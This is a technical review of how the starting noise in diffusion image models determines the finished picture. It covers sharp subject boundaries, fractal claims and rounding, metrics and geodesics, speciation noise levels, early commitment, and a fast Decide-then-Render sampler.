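On the slices of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the derivatives of the learned log Z changed abruptly where the subject of the picture changed. The same analysis of StyleGAN3, which generates a picture in a single pass, gave one smooth convex surface. This difference may come from the training data rather than from single-pass generation, because developers usually train StyleGAN models on one kind of picture, such as faces.

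### Curved paths hardly beat straight ones

A metric also defines shortest paths, called geodesics. If the maps are right, pictures should change more smoothly along a geodesic than along a straight line across the slice. Lobashev and colleagues compared their geodesics with straight lines and with geodesics from an older approach, which estimates J directly from small differences between CLIP features. They measured the length of each path by adding up the changes between consecutive pictures.

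| Measure | Straight line | New geodesic | Older geodesic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP length | 73.6 ± 3.5 | 72.3 ± 4.0 | 73.6 ± 4.4 |
| Pixel length (millions) | 2.76 ± 0.03 | 2.77 ± 0.02 | 2.74 ± 0.04 |
| Perceptual path length | 3.17 ± 0.23 | 3.12 ± 0.16 | 3.19 ± 0.21 |
| Mean curvature | 0 | 0.37 ± 0.69 | 1.33 ± 0.53 |

The new geodesics were 1.8% shorter than straight lines in CLIP distance and 1.6% shorter in perceptual path length, which uses the features of another vision network. Both differences were well within the spread. In pixels, the new geodesics were slightly longer. Lobashev and colleagues describe their paths as on par with the alternatives.

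The older geodesics should have had the smallest CLIP length, because they minimise it. Their length only equalled that of the straight lines, so the search evidently didn't find the shortest paths. Lobashev and colleagues attribute the erratic turns of these paths to noise in the finite differences, and the same noise could explain their length.

The gains could be this small even if the boundaries are sharp. If a boundary separates a lion from a mountain, every path from one to the other has to cross it, and the jump adds a similar CLIP distance wherever the path crosses. A curved path can save length only by avoiding unnecessary crossings or by changing the picture less between crossings. The table therefore provides little evidence about how sharp the boundaries are, and that evidence comes instead from magnifying them.

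### Is the boundary fractal?

Lobashev and colleagues magnified one boundary repeatedly. In the last magnification, neighbouring pictures only 10⁻⁵ apart in the slice coordinates still switch between a mountain and a lion, with no clean line between the two kinds. The paper reports self-similar patterns at ever finer scales and calls the boundary fractal. The poster describes lions and mountains that "permeate each other at increasingly fine scales", and the plain-language summary uses the more cautious term "fractal-like".

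A fractal boundary has a measurable property that a merely complicated one lacks. Pick pairs of points a distance ε apart on the slice and count the fraction f(ε) whose pictures show different subjects. For small ε,

f(ε) ∝ ε^γ

and the dimension of the boundary is 2 − γ. A smooth curve has γ = 1 and dimension 1, so bringing the points a hundred times closer makes disagreements a hundred times rarer. With a boundary of dimension 1.5, disagreements become only ten times rarer.

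Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, applied this test to a different kind of AI model, which solves puzzles such as Sudoku by repeatedly updating an internal state. They varied the starting state over random two-dimensional slices, usually on a 200 × 200 grid, and recorded how many rounds each run took to settle on an answer. They counted how often points one to five grid steps apart gave different results, and repeated the measurement at successive magnifications. Some models had the same exponent at every scale, as a true fractal should. Others produced "slim fractals", which look intricate at first but whose dimension falls as the magnification increases, until the boundary is an ordinary curve.

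Lobashev and colleagues show magnified pictures but report no such exponent. With exact arithmetic, their sampler should produce at most a slim fractal. It applies a smooth network a fixed number of times, so its boundaries should look like ordinary curves under enough magnification. It is not yet known whether the intricate structure continues down to 10⁻⁵.

*Fractals made Practical* (Dooms, 2026) also connects DDIM with fractals. It treats the sampler as the kind of system once used for fractal image compression and calculates the dimension of its attractor, the set of images that applying the whole sampler repeatedly would lead to. The boundary is a set of starting noises, so the attractor's dimension doesn't measure how intricate the boundary is. Dooms also proves that if every sampling step satisfied a certain contraction condition, the entire map would bring any two inputs closer together.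 Such a map would have no steep regions, so a model that switches from a mountain to a lion after a tiny change in noise must violate the condition somewhere.

### What rounding could do to a flat boundary

Lobashev and colleagues mention "float16 accuracy", which suggests that they used half precision, but they don't specify for which parts of the computation. If the noise was in half precision, a step of 10⁻⁵ on the slice left most of the noise values unchanged and moved a few by a full rounding step, about 0.001 for values near 1.

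Even a flat boundary could look fractal under these conditions. Suppose the picture shows a lion when n·z is positive and a mountain when it is negative, where z is the starting noise and n is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the boundary. Rounding adds an error e to the noise, typically about 0.0002 in each number. Because n has length 1, the combined error n·e is also typically about 0.0002.

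Moving across the boundary on the slice changes n·z by roughly 2 per unit of α or β. An error of 0.0002 in n·z therefore shifts the crossing by about 0.0002/2 = 10⁻⁴. Because the shift varies from place to place, lions and mountains would be mixed together within about 10⁻⁴ of the true boundary.

The last published magnification, with its spacing of 10⁻⁵, would fit within this band. Moving from one point to the next changes n·z by about 0.00002, while the rounding error changes by about 0.00008. Rounding would therefore affect the subject of the picture more than the position on the slice does.

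The mixture would also look self-similar. As α increases, one number after another jumps to its next rounded value, sometimes raising n·z and sometimes lowering it. The rounding error therefore behaves like a random walk, so a change in α that is a hundred times larger changes the error only about ten times as much. The boundary between the positive and negative parts of a random surface like this is a fractal of dimension 1.5. In this simple model, the pattern would appear at scales from about 10⁻⁴ down to about 10⁻⁷.

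Rounding could have some effect at even smaller scales. A step of 10⁻⁸ changes only two or three of the 16,384 numbers. But if the network also runs in half precision, each layer rounds its results, and changing a single input number can alter many of those rounding errors.

Rounding may not have caused the published pattern, but if the noise was in half precision, a mixture of lions and mountains at 10⁻⁵ is weak evidence for a fractal boundary. Measuring a fractal dimension at that scale wouldn't prove the boundary is fractal either, because rounding alone can produce one.

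Repeating the magnification in single precision would be a good test of whether the intricacy comes from the model or from rounding. The rounding steps are 8,192 times finer than in half precision, so the band around a flat boundary would shrink to about 10⁻⁸. If lions and mountains were still intermingled at 10⁻⁵, the intricacy would almost certainly come from the model. Patterns at coarser scales, such as 10⁻², are already better evidence that it does, because the rounding of the noise is too small to create them.

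Two almost identical noise arrays produced images of a mountain and a lion, which is evidence of a steep region whether or not the boundary is fractal.

### A pixel-based network and a little fresh noise

The boundaries disappeared when Lobashev and colleagues replaced CLIP with U²-Net, which can find any picture's position on the slice from its pixels. The two results are consistent, because only the CLIP distances account for how much the picture visibly changes. The smooth U²-Net landscape therefore shows that the boundaries separate subjects, and it gives no sign that the sampler skips or confuses positions on the slice.

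The researchers then let the sampler add a little fresh noise, with η = 0.1, which gives the noise a tenth of the amplitude that DDPM adds. The U²-Net landscape stayed the same, but the CLIP landscape became smoother and lost its sharp boundaries. Near a former boundary, the subject varies from run to run, so the probability of a lion changes gradually across the slice. Each picture can still show a clear lion or a clear mountain rather than something in between.

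### Coarse boundaries first, finer ones later

In the first paper, Lobashev and colleagues mapped only finished pictures. In the 2025 workshop paper, they also made maps at intermediate stages of sampling. They divided a slice of Dreamshaper 8's starting noise into an even grid, ran the sampler from every point and computed the CLIP features of the clean estimate at successive noise levels. They estimated J directly from the differences between neighbouring grid points, rather than using log Z as before. They then plotted the determinant of JᵀJ, the square of the factor by which the map from slice to CLIP features stretches a small area.

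At high noise levels, the determinant was close to zero almost everywhere. Narrow ridges then appeared and branched, dividing the slice into regions with little variation inside them. Finer ridges formed within those regions as the noise decreased. Towards the end, the pattern stabilised and the average determinant levelled off.

The low values at the start are expected because the first clean estimates are blurs that look much the same whatever the starting noise. The noise has fixed the final picture by then, so the boundaries already exist, and the maps show only when the differences across them become visible in the clean estimate.

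The determinant is also an imperfect measure of steepness. It multiplies the stretching in two perpendicular directions, so it can be small at a very steep boundary if the picture hardly changes along the boundary. For example, if the CLIP features change at a rate of 100 across the boundary and 0.01 along it, the determinant is (100 × 0.01)² = 1. A gentle region with a rate of 3 in both directions has a determinant of (3 × 3)² = 81. The largest stretching factor alone would identify steep regions more reliably, and it can be computed from the same matrix JᵀJ.

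The workshop paper shows four pairs of neighbouring grid points, such as (0.51, 0.50) and (0.51, 0.51). In each pair, the clean estimates look alike early in the run and later become different pictures. This fits the theory that modes split one after another, but four selected pairs can't establish how common such splits are.

### Edits that need more or less noise

The workshop paper also links boundaries to a common way of editing pictures, in which the editor runs DDIM backwards from a picture to a partly noisy array, then forwards again with a new prompt. Stopping the backward run early preserves more of the original picture but limits how much the new prompt can change. Lobashev and colleagues reasoned that an edit should be easy if the old and new pictures still lie in the same region at the chosen noise level. If a boundary already separates them, the editor has to run DDIM further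 back, to a step before the split.

They give two examples:

| Original picture | Position on the slice | New prompt | Required starting step |
|---|---|---|---|
| An eye | (0.99, 0.11) | "a green eyed cat" | 11 |
| A cat in mountains | (0.80, 0.62) | "snow mountains" | 23 |

Step numbers start at the noisy end. If the run had 50 steps, as in the first paper, the eye edit had to undo 39 steps and the mountain edit 27.

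The explanation is plausible, but the examples are a weak test of it. Turning an eye into a green-eyed cat looks like a bigger change than adding snow to mountains, and bigger changes might need more noise even in a model without sharp boundaries. Lobashev and colleagues say that editing success correlates with when modes split, but give no correlation coefficient. A better test would compare edits of similar visual size that do and don't cross an early boundary.

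### An objection to pulled-back metrics

Calculating JᵀJ for a map is called pulling back a metric, because it uses distances between outputs to define distances between inputs. Karczewski, Heinonen and colleagues (2025), in *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models*, argue that this approach is "fundamentally flawed" for a deterministic diffusion sampler.

Their proof uses the pulled-back metric, under which a path through the starting noises is as long as the corresponding path through the pictures. If distances between pictures are Euclidean (measured pixel by pixel), the shortest path between two pictures is a straight line. An ideal deterministic sampler is bijective, meaning that every array of pixel values comes from exactly one starting noise. Some path through the noises therefore produces that straight line, and this path is the geodesic.

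A straight line between two pictures is a cross-fade, so the halfway point between a lion and a mountain is a double exposure of both. The geodesics therefore do not depend on which pictures are realistic and are useless for finding a natural transition.

The theorem doesn't apply to the CLIP-based paths in the table above, because its proof needs a bijective map into a space with straight-line distances, and the map from starting noise to CLIP features isn't bijective. It turns 16,384 numbers into 512, so many noises must share the same features, and many lists of 512 numbers may not correspond to any picture. On a two-dimensional slice, the features form a curved surface within the 512-dimensional space. The straight line between two points on that surface will usually leave it, so the geodesic has to bend.

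A weaker version of the objection might still apply to paths that can go anywhere in the noise space. With 16,384 numbers to adjust, a search might find noises whose CLIP features lie close to the straight line, but this would not guarantee that the pictures along the path looked natural.

The objection concerns shortest paths, not local sensitivity. Karczewski and colleagues explain that the pulled-back metric measures how much an infinitesimal change to the noise changes the output. That measurement is what we need to map steep regions, whether or not the metric's shortest paths are useful.

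They also show that switching to a fully random sampler doesn't make the Fisher metric on starting noises useful. The distribution of finished pictures is then almost independent of the starting noise, so the metric is close to zero everywhere. With a deterministic sampler, the metric is infinite. The boundaries that Lobashev and colleagues found depend on using a deterministic sampler and on CLIP to make the metric finite.

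Karczewski and colleagues propose a metric on partly noisy arrays at all noise levels. A geodesic between two pictures under this metric adds just enough noise to erase what is specific to the first, then removes noise to bring in the second. The workshop paper calculated one such geodesic for a one-dimensional example but kept the CLIP metric for its maps of real pictures.

The new metric would not be a direct replacement there. Karczewski and colleagues compared its distances with LPIPS, the measure calibrated against human judgements, on 20 pairs of photographs from each of ten classes, and found a correlation of about −0.07. The new metric doesn't measure how different two pictures look, so it can't show where a small change in noise turns a mountain into a lion.

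## When a sampling run settles on its picture

With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise determines the picture, but the boundaries in Stable Diffusion 1.5 appeared in the clean estimates only as the noise level fell. When a run settles on its picture therefore means when the outcome becomes detectable, which depends on the detection method.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) make this point with information theory in *From Seeds to Semantics*. Every array in a deterministic run, including the initial pure noise, determines the finished picture, so in principle each one contains complete information about the subject. The difficulty of extracting that information changes during the run.

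### Decision times in theory

If the sampler adds fresh noise during the run, "deciding" has a more literal meaning. In *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024) tested this by stopping a run partway, making two copies of the noisy array and finishing each with its own random noise. With two equally common classes, copies made very early end in the same class half the time, while copies made late always do. They call this change speciation.

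They also predict when it happens. Suppose a collection contains two very different classes, such as pandas and seashores. The direction in which its pictures vary most then mainly separates the classes. Let Λ be the variance along that direction. In a noisy array, the pictures contribute a variance of ᾱΛ along it and the noise contributes about 1. The noise hides the class as long as ᾱΛ is well below 1, so speciation comes at about

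ᾱ = 1/Λ

The two-Gaussian example gives nearly the same answer. With narrow modes at −10 and +10, Λ is about 100, and the density of the noisy data develops two peaks at ᾱ ≈ 0.01.

| Collection | Numbers per picture | Λ | Predicted ᾱ | Predicted σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 16×16 pixels | 768 | 3.05 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,024 | 7.66 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| ImageNet, 32×32 pixels | 3,072 | 12.1 | 0.083 | 0.77 |
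| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 16.7 | 0.060 | 0.80 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 12,288 | 60.5 | 0.017 | 0.89 |

Biroli and colleagues trained a diffusion model on two classes from each of five image collections. In all five, the share of copies ending in the same class rose from a half to nearly one around the predicted noise level. Because the rise is gradual, the exact threshold is a matter of convention.

The two ImageNet rows are for the same classes at different image sizes. Doubling the side length quadruples both the number of pixels and Λ. This moves speciation to a higher noise level, because a broad pattern is easier to detect when more pixels carry it. Values of σ from models of small and large pictures are therefore not directly comparable.

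With more than two classes, there are several decision times. *Theory of Speciation Transitions in Diffusion Models with General Class Structure* (Achilli, Benedetti and colleagues, 2026) calculates a separate speciation time for each pair of classes, whatever other classes the collection contains.

Classes with the same average picture separate later, because they differ only in how the pixels vary together. For pictures made of N numbers, the signal fraction at speciation scales as 1/N if the averages differ and as 1/√N if they are the same. With N = 16,384, and ignoring constant factors, these fractions are about 0.00006 and 0.008.

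Some researchers describe the same phenomenon as critical windows, narrow ranges of noise levels in which a particular feature settles. *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds these windows by tracking how uncertain the class remains given only the noisy array. It applies this measure to Stable Diffusion and EDM2-XS, a smaller image model.

The copying test is useless for a deterministic sampler, because identical copies stay identical. Biroli and colleagues argue that their formula still holds, since deterministic and random samplers pass through the same distribution of arrays at every noise level. The formula does hold for the distribution, which splits into two groups at the same point for both samplers. But it doesn't establish when the outcome of a particular run becomes visible, or when two neighbouring runs diverge.

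### Neighbouring runs that end differently

In *Early Semantic Commitment in Diffusion Sampling*, Reichherzer (2026) studied neighbouring runs directly, using a method called Trajectory Sensitivity Analysis. The method runs pairs of nearby starting noises through DDIM. A pair counts as flipped if its two finished pictures differ in meaning, and as stable otherwise. The analysis then searches the runs for the first noise level at which flipped pairs differ from stable ones.

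The simplest statistic is the root-mean-square difference between the two noisy arrays. For arrays x and x′ with D numbers each, it is

RMSE = ‖x − x′‖ / √D

By this measure, flipped pairs can be distinguished from stable ones only around ᾱ = 10⁻² (σ ≈ 0.91). The clean estimates show a difference much earlier, at about ᾱ = 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ (σ ≈ 0.987), where the signal fraction is about 60 times smaller.

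The noise schedule determines how much of the run lies between these levels. With the schedule that Chen and colleagues used, which is common in older models, a 100-step run reaches the first level after about 7 steps and the second after about 32. Stable Diffusion 1.5 starts past the first level, because even its noisiest arrays have a signal fraction of about 0.005.

Reichherzer calls the early statistic a "transverse secant defect", but the published abstract gives no formula for it. Judging by the name, it takes the difference between the clean estimates at the two ends of a pair, much as a secant slope uses two points on a curve, and measures how far that difference strays sideways from some expected direction.

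The clean estimates differ before the arrays do because each DDIM step adds the clean estimate to the next array with a weight of about √ᾱ. At ᾱ = 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ this weight is 0.013, so a difference between two clean estimates adds 1.3% of its size to the difference between the arrays. At ᾱ = 10⁻² it adds 10%.

The early signal is also a difference between group averages, which may be far too small to show whether a particular pair will flip. Suppose that lions and mountains sit at +10 and −10 along one direction, with very little spread. If u is a noisy array's position along that direction, the ideal clean estimate is

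x̂₀ = 10 · tanh(10√ᾱ · u / (1−ᾱ))

The boundary is at u = 0, and pairs that flip mostly lie close to it. A small change in u moves the clean estimate only 1.7% less at u = 1 than at the boundary when ᾱ = 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, but 59% less when ᾱ = 10⁻². Averaging over thousands of pairs can reveal the 1.7% difference even if other variation is much larger in every pair.

To test whether flips could be predicted for individual pairs, Reichherzer trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a run's statistics to predict whether the pair will flip. Reichherzer tested it on pairs from seeds not used in training and scored it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random flipped pair above a random stable one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The probe became useful only at signal fractions larger than the one where the group averages first differed.

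A textbook formula accounts for the delay. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) treats the two groups as Gaussian clouds with the same covariance Σ and averages μ₁ and μ₂. Their separation, the Mahalanobis distance, is

Δ = √[(μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂)]

and the best possible AUC is Φ(Δ/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A separation of 0.1 gives an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing, although 10,000 pairs in each group would reveal it clearly. A separation of 1 gives 0.76, and 2 gives 0.92. Reichherzer put measured values into an LDA calculation of this kind and reproduced the probe's AUC along the run with a typical error of 0.012. So single-pair prediction doesn't need an event of its own. It improves as the two groups drift apart relative to their spread.

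The abstract doesn't name the model, the pictures or the distance between the paired noises, and the distance matters. In the two-Gaussian example with modes at −10 and +10 and a spread of 2, two runs that start on opposite sides of the boundary separate as follows:

| Signal fraction ᾱ | Gap, starting 0.1 apart | Gap, starting 0.001 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.0016 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.053 |
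| 0.5 | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 13 | 6.6 |

The closer pair takes longer to separate, although the data and the boundary are the same. The level of 10⁻² is therefore not a constant of the model and would probably change if the experiment used closer pairs. A bisection search also can't save much computation by stopping its runs early, because it needs a reliable answer for each individual pair, and the two runs stay together longer as the bracket shrinks.

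### Layout comes before detail

Duan and colleagues studied how soon the clean estimate resembles the finished picture in typical single runs, instead of neighbouring pairs. They divided both the estimate and the picture into five bands, from broad patterns to fine detail, and computed the cosine similarity in each band. Before comparing them, they subtracted the average over several seeds with the same prompt. Otherwise, the estimate and picture for a red barn prompt would match simply because every picture contains a red barn.

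The table gives the noise level at which the similarity reached 0.5 in 50-step runs. Frequency is the number of times a pattern repeats across the picture.

| Frequency | FLUX.1-dev | Qwen-Image | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | 0.987 | 0.958 | above 0.99 |
| 4 to 8 | 0.987 | 0.979 | 0.979 |
| 8 to 16 | 0.973 | 0.958 | 0.964 |
| 16 to 32 | 0.935 | 0.911 | 0.922 |
| Above 32 | 0.860 | 0.820 | 0.850 |

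All but the finest band reached 0.5 while σ was above 0.9. In one FLUX.1-dev run, a woman's pose and hat were recognisable in the clean estimate at σ ≈ 0.97, and an orb in her hand appeared by σ ≈ 0.9. After that, the composition stayed the same and the run added detail.

The order follows from the same reasoning as the speciation formula. In a band where the pictures have variance V, signal and noise are equally strong when σ/(1−σ) = √V. The coarse bands have 100 to 1,000 times as much variance per number as the finest one. If the finest band settles at σ = 0.86, where σ/(1−σ) is 6.1, a band with 100 times the variance should settle where the ratio is 10 times as large, at σ = 0.984. Across 146 measurements, the fitted exponent of V was 0.44, close to the predicted 0.5.

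Duan and colleagues then tested which part of the starting noise determines the composition. They split the noise into a coarse part, the averages of 2×2 blocks, and a fine part, the remainder. They redrew one part at random, kept the other and ran the model again. After they redrew the fine part, the early clean estimates had a cosine similarity of 0.86 to 0.98 with the original ones in all four models tested (the fourth was FLUX.2-dev). After they redrew the coarse part, the similarity was within 0.04 of zero.

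The fine part makes up three quarters of the noise's squared length, so redrawing it moves the noise 87% as far as replacing all the noise would, yet the composition survives. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that SDXL is more sensitive to broad patterns. In *Seeds of Structure*, Wang, Wan and colleagues also found that layout and lighting depend mostly on the low-frequency part of the noise, both in models that work on pixels and in those that work on compressed pictures.

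The clean estimate can agree with the finished picture early on even if the model hasn't chosen between separate kinds of picture. If the pictures followed a single Gaussian distribution, there would be no modes to choose from, but the estimate would still point roughly towards the finished picture from the first step, because it would be the same picture with its variations shrunk towards the average. For the coarsest band, a linear model of this sort predicted a similarity of about 0.9 at the first step. Duan and colleagues measured 0.79 to 0.86 without guidance, so most of the early layout looks like a linear response to the noise.

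Guidance lowered the similarity at the first step to between 0.35 and 0.63. The guided velocity subtracts a multiple of the model's response without a prompt, which hides part of the composition at first. The layout emerged later when guidance was stronger.

Steep regions come from the nonlinear part of the generative map. Averages over typical noises barely test this part. Sampling runs that start from two noises on either side of a boundary could share an early layout, such as a pale shape against a dark background, and only later develop into a lion and a mountain.

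### Deciding at low resolution, then rendering

Early steps matter a great deal when a sampler takes only a few. The standard 4-step schedule of FLUX.1-dev crosses the whole range from σ = 1 to σ = 0.9 in one step. Its pictures had an average LPIPS distance of 0.62 from 50-step pictures made from the same noise. Pictures from a different seed were closer to the 50-step pictures, at 0.58, and 100-step pictures from the same noise were only 0.20 away. Some of the 0.62 comes from blur rather than a different composition.

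Duan and colleagues measured how much of the difference between a few-step picture and a 50-step picture arises early in sampling. They ran a few-step schedule, already tuned for its number of steps, until the noise level σ was near 0.9. They then replaced its noisy array with the one from the 50-step run at the same noise level and let the schedule finish. This reduced the LPIPS distance to the 50-step picture by 25% to 52%, depending on the model and the number of steps. The remaining distance came from the steps after σ ≈ 0.9.

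Later steps don't repair the early loss. Duan and colleagues took pictures finished in 3 steps, mixed their original noise back in and continued with many small steps. This recovered the 50-step picture only when they went back to a noise level above 0.99, almost to the start.

Their remedy is a sampler called Decide-then-Render, which uses the existing models without further training. For a picture of 1024×1024 pixels from FLUX.1-dev, it works like this:

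1. Average the starting noise over 2×2 blocks and double the result, which restores the variance to 1. This gives starting noise for a 512×512 picture.
2. Run the model on it at σ = 1, 0.967 and 0.933. These three small steps take about as long as one full-size step.
3. Enlarge the last clean estimate and mix it with the original full-size noise in the proportions for σ = 0.9.
4. Finish with three full-size steps, at σ = 0.9, 0.76 and 0.51.

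The whole run takes 1.31 seconds, compared with 15.2 seconds for 50 steps. The table gives the LPIPS distance from the 50-step picture for both this run's picture and the one from the tuned full-size schedule. A budget of 2 or 4 means the computing time of 2 or 4 full-size steps.

| Model | Tuned schedule, budget 2 | Decide-then-Render, budget 2 | Tuned schedule, budget 4 | Decide-then-Render, budget 4 |
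|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.697 | 0.598 | 0.491 | 0.457 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.622 | 0.532 | 0.399 | 0.379 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.651 | 0.587 | 0.456 | 0.449 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.693 | 0.661 | 0.553 | 0.543 |

The advantage is clear at a budget of 2 and small at 4, where the difference on Qwen-Image is within statistical error. Ten people also compared FLUX.1-dev pictures from Decide-then-Render with pictures from five other fast methods. In 86% of 1,040 trials, they judged the Decide-then-Render picture closer to the 50-step one. A method that keeps all 50 steps but computes only some of them in full comes closer still, though it is only about five times faster than full sampling.

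On FLUX.1-dev, using completely fresh noise in step 3 raised the LPIPS distance by 0.084. Redrawing only the coarse part of the noise raised it by 0.081, and redrawing only the fine part raised it by 0.017. The coarse noise therefore still affects the composition at σ = 0.9, even though the clean estimate already shows that composition.

Quick previews can help users choose among seeds before doing a full run. Duan and colleagues used an automatic rating of picture quality to pick the best of four seeds per prompt from such previews. Choosing from Decide-then-Render previews with a budget of 3 gave 32% of the improvement available from comparing the full 50-step pictures, while choosing from previews made with the standard 3-step schedule gave 2%. The previews are least faithful for lettering and small details. They may also be unreliable for starting noises close to a boundary, where a small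 sampling error can change the subject.

### Reading a smile from noise

Anyone can see the layout by looking at the clean estimate. Chen and colleagues tested whether a network could predict a specific feature of the finished picture, such as a smile, from the noisy array alone. They generated 170,000 faces of 64×64 pixels with 100-step DDIM and no prompt, then used a classifier trained on real photographs to label each finished face as smiling or not. At each of 21 points along the run, they trained a separate probe to predict the label from the array at that point. Half of the test faces were smiling, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

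The probe was right 60.87% of the time from the starting noise alone. For comparison, Chen and colleagues mixed the finished faces with fresh noise to the same noise levels and trained probes on the results. At the noisiest level, these probes scored 50.37%, no better than guessing.

Both kinds of array contain about 0.7% of the finished picture's amplitude at that level, but the starting noise of a DDIM run produced the face, while fresh noise is unrelated to it. The advantage of the real runs peaked at 14.4 percentage points and disappeared at the end, where both paths arrive at the same picture. The effect was smaller for predicting whether the face looked male, with 58.93% from the starting noise and about 51% from the comparison.

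Accuracy varied widely between runs. For each of seven features, including smiling and black hair, Chen and colleagues sorted the faces into five groups by how confidently the classifier had labelled the finished picture, and trained separate probes for each group.

| Point in the run | Most confident fifth | Least confident fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | 74–89% | 49–52% |
| Halfway (ᾱ = 0.086, σ ≈ 0.77) | 90–97% | 51–57% |
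| Finished picture | 99–100% | 61–86% |

Part of the gap comes from the labels. A faint smile may get either label, so even a probe given the finished picture can't predict the label reliably. But probes could hardly predict the label from the starting noises in the least confident group, which suggests that these noises lie near the boundary between smiling and not smiling.

However, low confidence can't be used to identify steep regions. Where the transition is gradual, noises near the boundary give ambiguous pictures, which fall in the least confident group. At a steep boundary, nearly identical noises give a clear lion and a clear mountain. Both pictures could fall in the most confident group, and their noises would be hard for a probe to tell apart.

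The probes had not simply memorised their training examples. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the labels in a similar experiment with CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 10.03%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among the ten classes. When they switched to DDPM for handwritten digits, which adds fresh noise at every step, the probes predicted labels from the starting noise no better for confidently labelled pictures than for the others.

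The probe's accuracy generally rose smoothly over the run. This doesn't contradict speciation theory, which describes when the distribution splits. A slight tendency in the noise can give a probe better than even odds before the split, and its accuracy can keep improving long afterwards.

### How far the noise levels agree

| σ | ᾱ | What becomes detectable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.993 | 0.00005 | A probe predicts a smile with 61% accuracy |
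| 0.987 | 0.00017 | Flipped and stable pairs differ on average in their clean estimates |
| 0.987 | 0.00017 | The broadest patterns reach a similarity of 0.5 in FLUX.1-dev |
| 0.909 | 0.01 | The arrays of flipped pairs move apart |
| 0.885 | 0.017 | Predicted speciation for LSUN |
| 0.860 | 0.026 | The finest patterns reach a similarity of 0.5 in FLUX.1-dev |

In all the studies, much of the outcome is detectable while the array still looks like pure noise. Together, their results suggest that slight statistical tendencies appear first, then broad layout, then visible separation and fine detail.

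The exact match at σ = 0.987 is probably a coincidence. Duan and colleagues chose a similarity threshold of 0.5, and a stricter threshold would give a lower noise level. Reichherzer's value depends on the model and perhaps on the number of pairs, since a larger sample can reveal a smaller difference. The σ scale also makes the results look closer than they are. From the first row to the fourth, σ falls by less than 0.1 while the signal fraction rises 200-fold.

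None of these studies measured secant slopes, so they don't show whether a run that settles early is less sensitive to its starting noise than one that settles late. In principle, a run's sensitivity is independent of when it settles, because the slope of the exact two-Gaussian map doesn't depend on the pace of sampling.

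## Sensitivity in newer and few-step models

A version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model, produced the mountain that became a lion, but newer models have steep regions too. *Irregularities of Latent Space Geometry in Diffusion Models*, a 2026 workshop paper, extends the evidence to more models and architectures. It discusses the effect of distillation (training a fast model to imitate a slower one) and few-step generation in Z-Image Turbo, the video model Wan2.1, and a distilled version of FLUX Klein. It also analyses the layers of diffusion transformers, the type of network in most newer models, to find which contribute most to the steepness of the whole map.

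The abstract doesn't give slopes, name the layers, or indicate whether distillation makes the map steeper or gentler. Other papers from 2026 report measurements or calculations of related quantities, and their results on distillation seem at first to contradict one another.

### Stretching and turning in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1

Liang and colleagues studied two flow models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1. At a starting noise z, they chose a small number P of random perpendicular directions, nudged the noise slightly along each one and recorded the change in the output. These changes form the columns of a matrix J, a small part of the full Jacobian. The eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_P of JᵀJ are the squares of the factors by which the map stretches small steps. Local scaling adds up their logarithms:

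ψ(z) = ½ Σ log λᵢ

This is the logarithm of the factor by which the map enlarges a small volume. The second quantity, local complexity, concerns V₁, the direction of greatest stretching. It compares V₁ at z with V₁ at nearby noises z′ and averages

‖V₁(z) − V₁(z′)‖ / ‖z − z′‖

Local complexity is therefore the rate at which the most sensitive direction turns as the noise changes. Neither local complexity nor local scaling is a slope. A linear map could stretch one direction by a factor of 10,000 and still have zero local complexity, because its most sensitive direction is the same everywhere. Local scaling has the same weakness as the determinant that Lobashev and colleagues mapped.

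Liang and colleagues also moved the noise slightly along V₁ and measured how much fine detail the resulting change contained. They did this for ordinary prompts, such as a chicken with a smooth beak, and for unusual ones, such as a chicken with teeth. The table gives their rank correlations, averaged over ten random selections of 500 samples.

| Model | Prompts | Complexity and detail | Scaling and detail | Scaling and complexity |
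|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Ordinary | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Unusual | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| FLUX.1 | Ordinary | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| FLUX.1 | Unusual | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.40 |

A small change to the noise alters more detail where the map stretches more, whatever the prompt. It also tends to alter more detail where the most sensitive direction turns faster, but for unusual prompts this link weakens in FLUX.1 and almost vanishes in Stable Diffusion 3.5. Liang and colleagues call this geometric decoupling. They argue that the curvature for these prompts comes from unstable boundaries between meanings instead of from detail. The correlations are better evidence for the decoupling than for this explanation, because the experiment didn't look for boundaries or check whether the subject of any picture changed.

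Liang and colleagues then tried to tell ordinary prompts from unusual ones using the geometry alone, measured by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing. Local complexity (the rate of turning) scored 0.427, local scaling (the amount of stretching) 0.199, and the ratio of complexity to detail 0.816. They count local scaling as a failure, but reversing its predictions raises its score to 0.801, almost as good as the ratio. Local scaling therefore does differ between ordinary and unusual prompts, and only local complexity is uninformative by itself.

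Their interpolation experiment comes closest to a test for steep regions. They followed the spherical path between two random noises in 20 equal steps and measured how far the finished compressed image moved at each step. The 20 movements added up to 5.7 times the distance between the first and last images for ordinary prompts, and 6.4 times for unusual ones. The average secant slope over one step was therefore greater than the slope over the whole path by the same factors.

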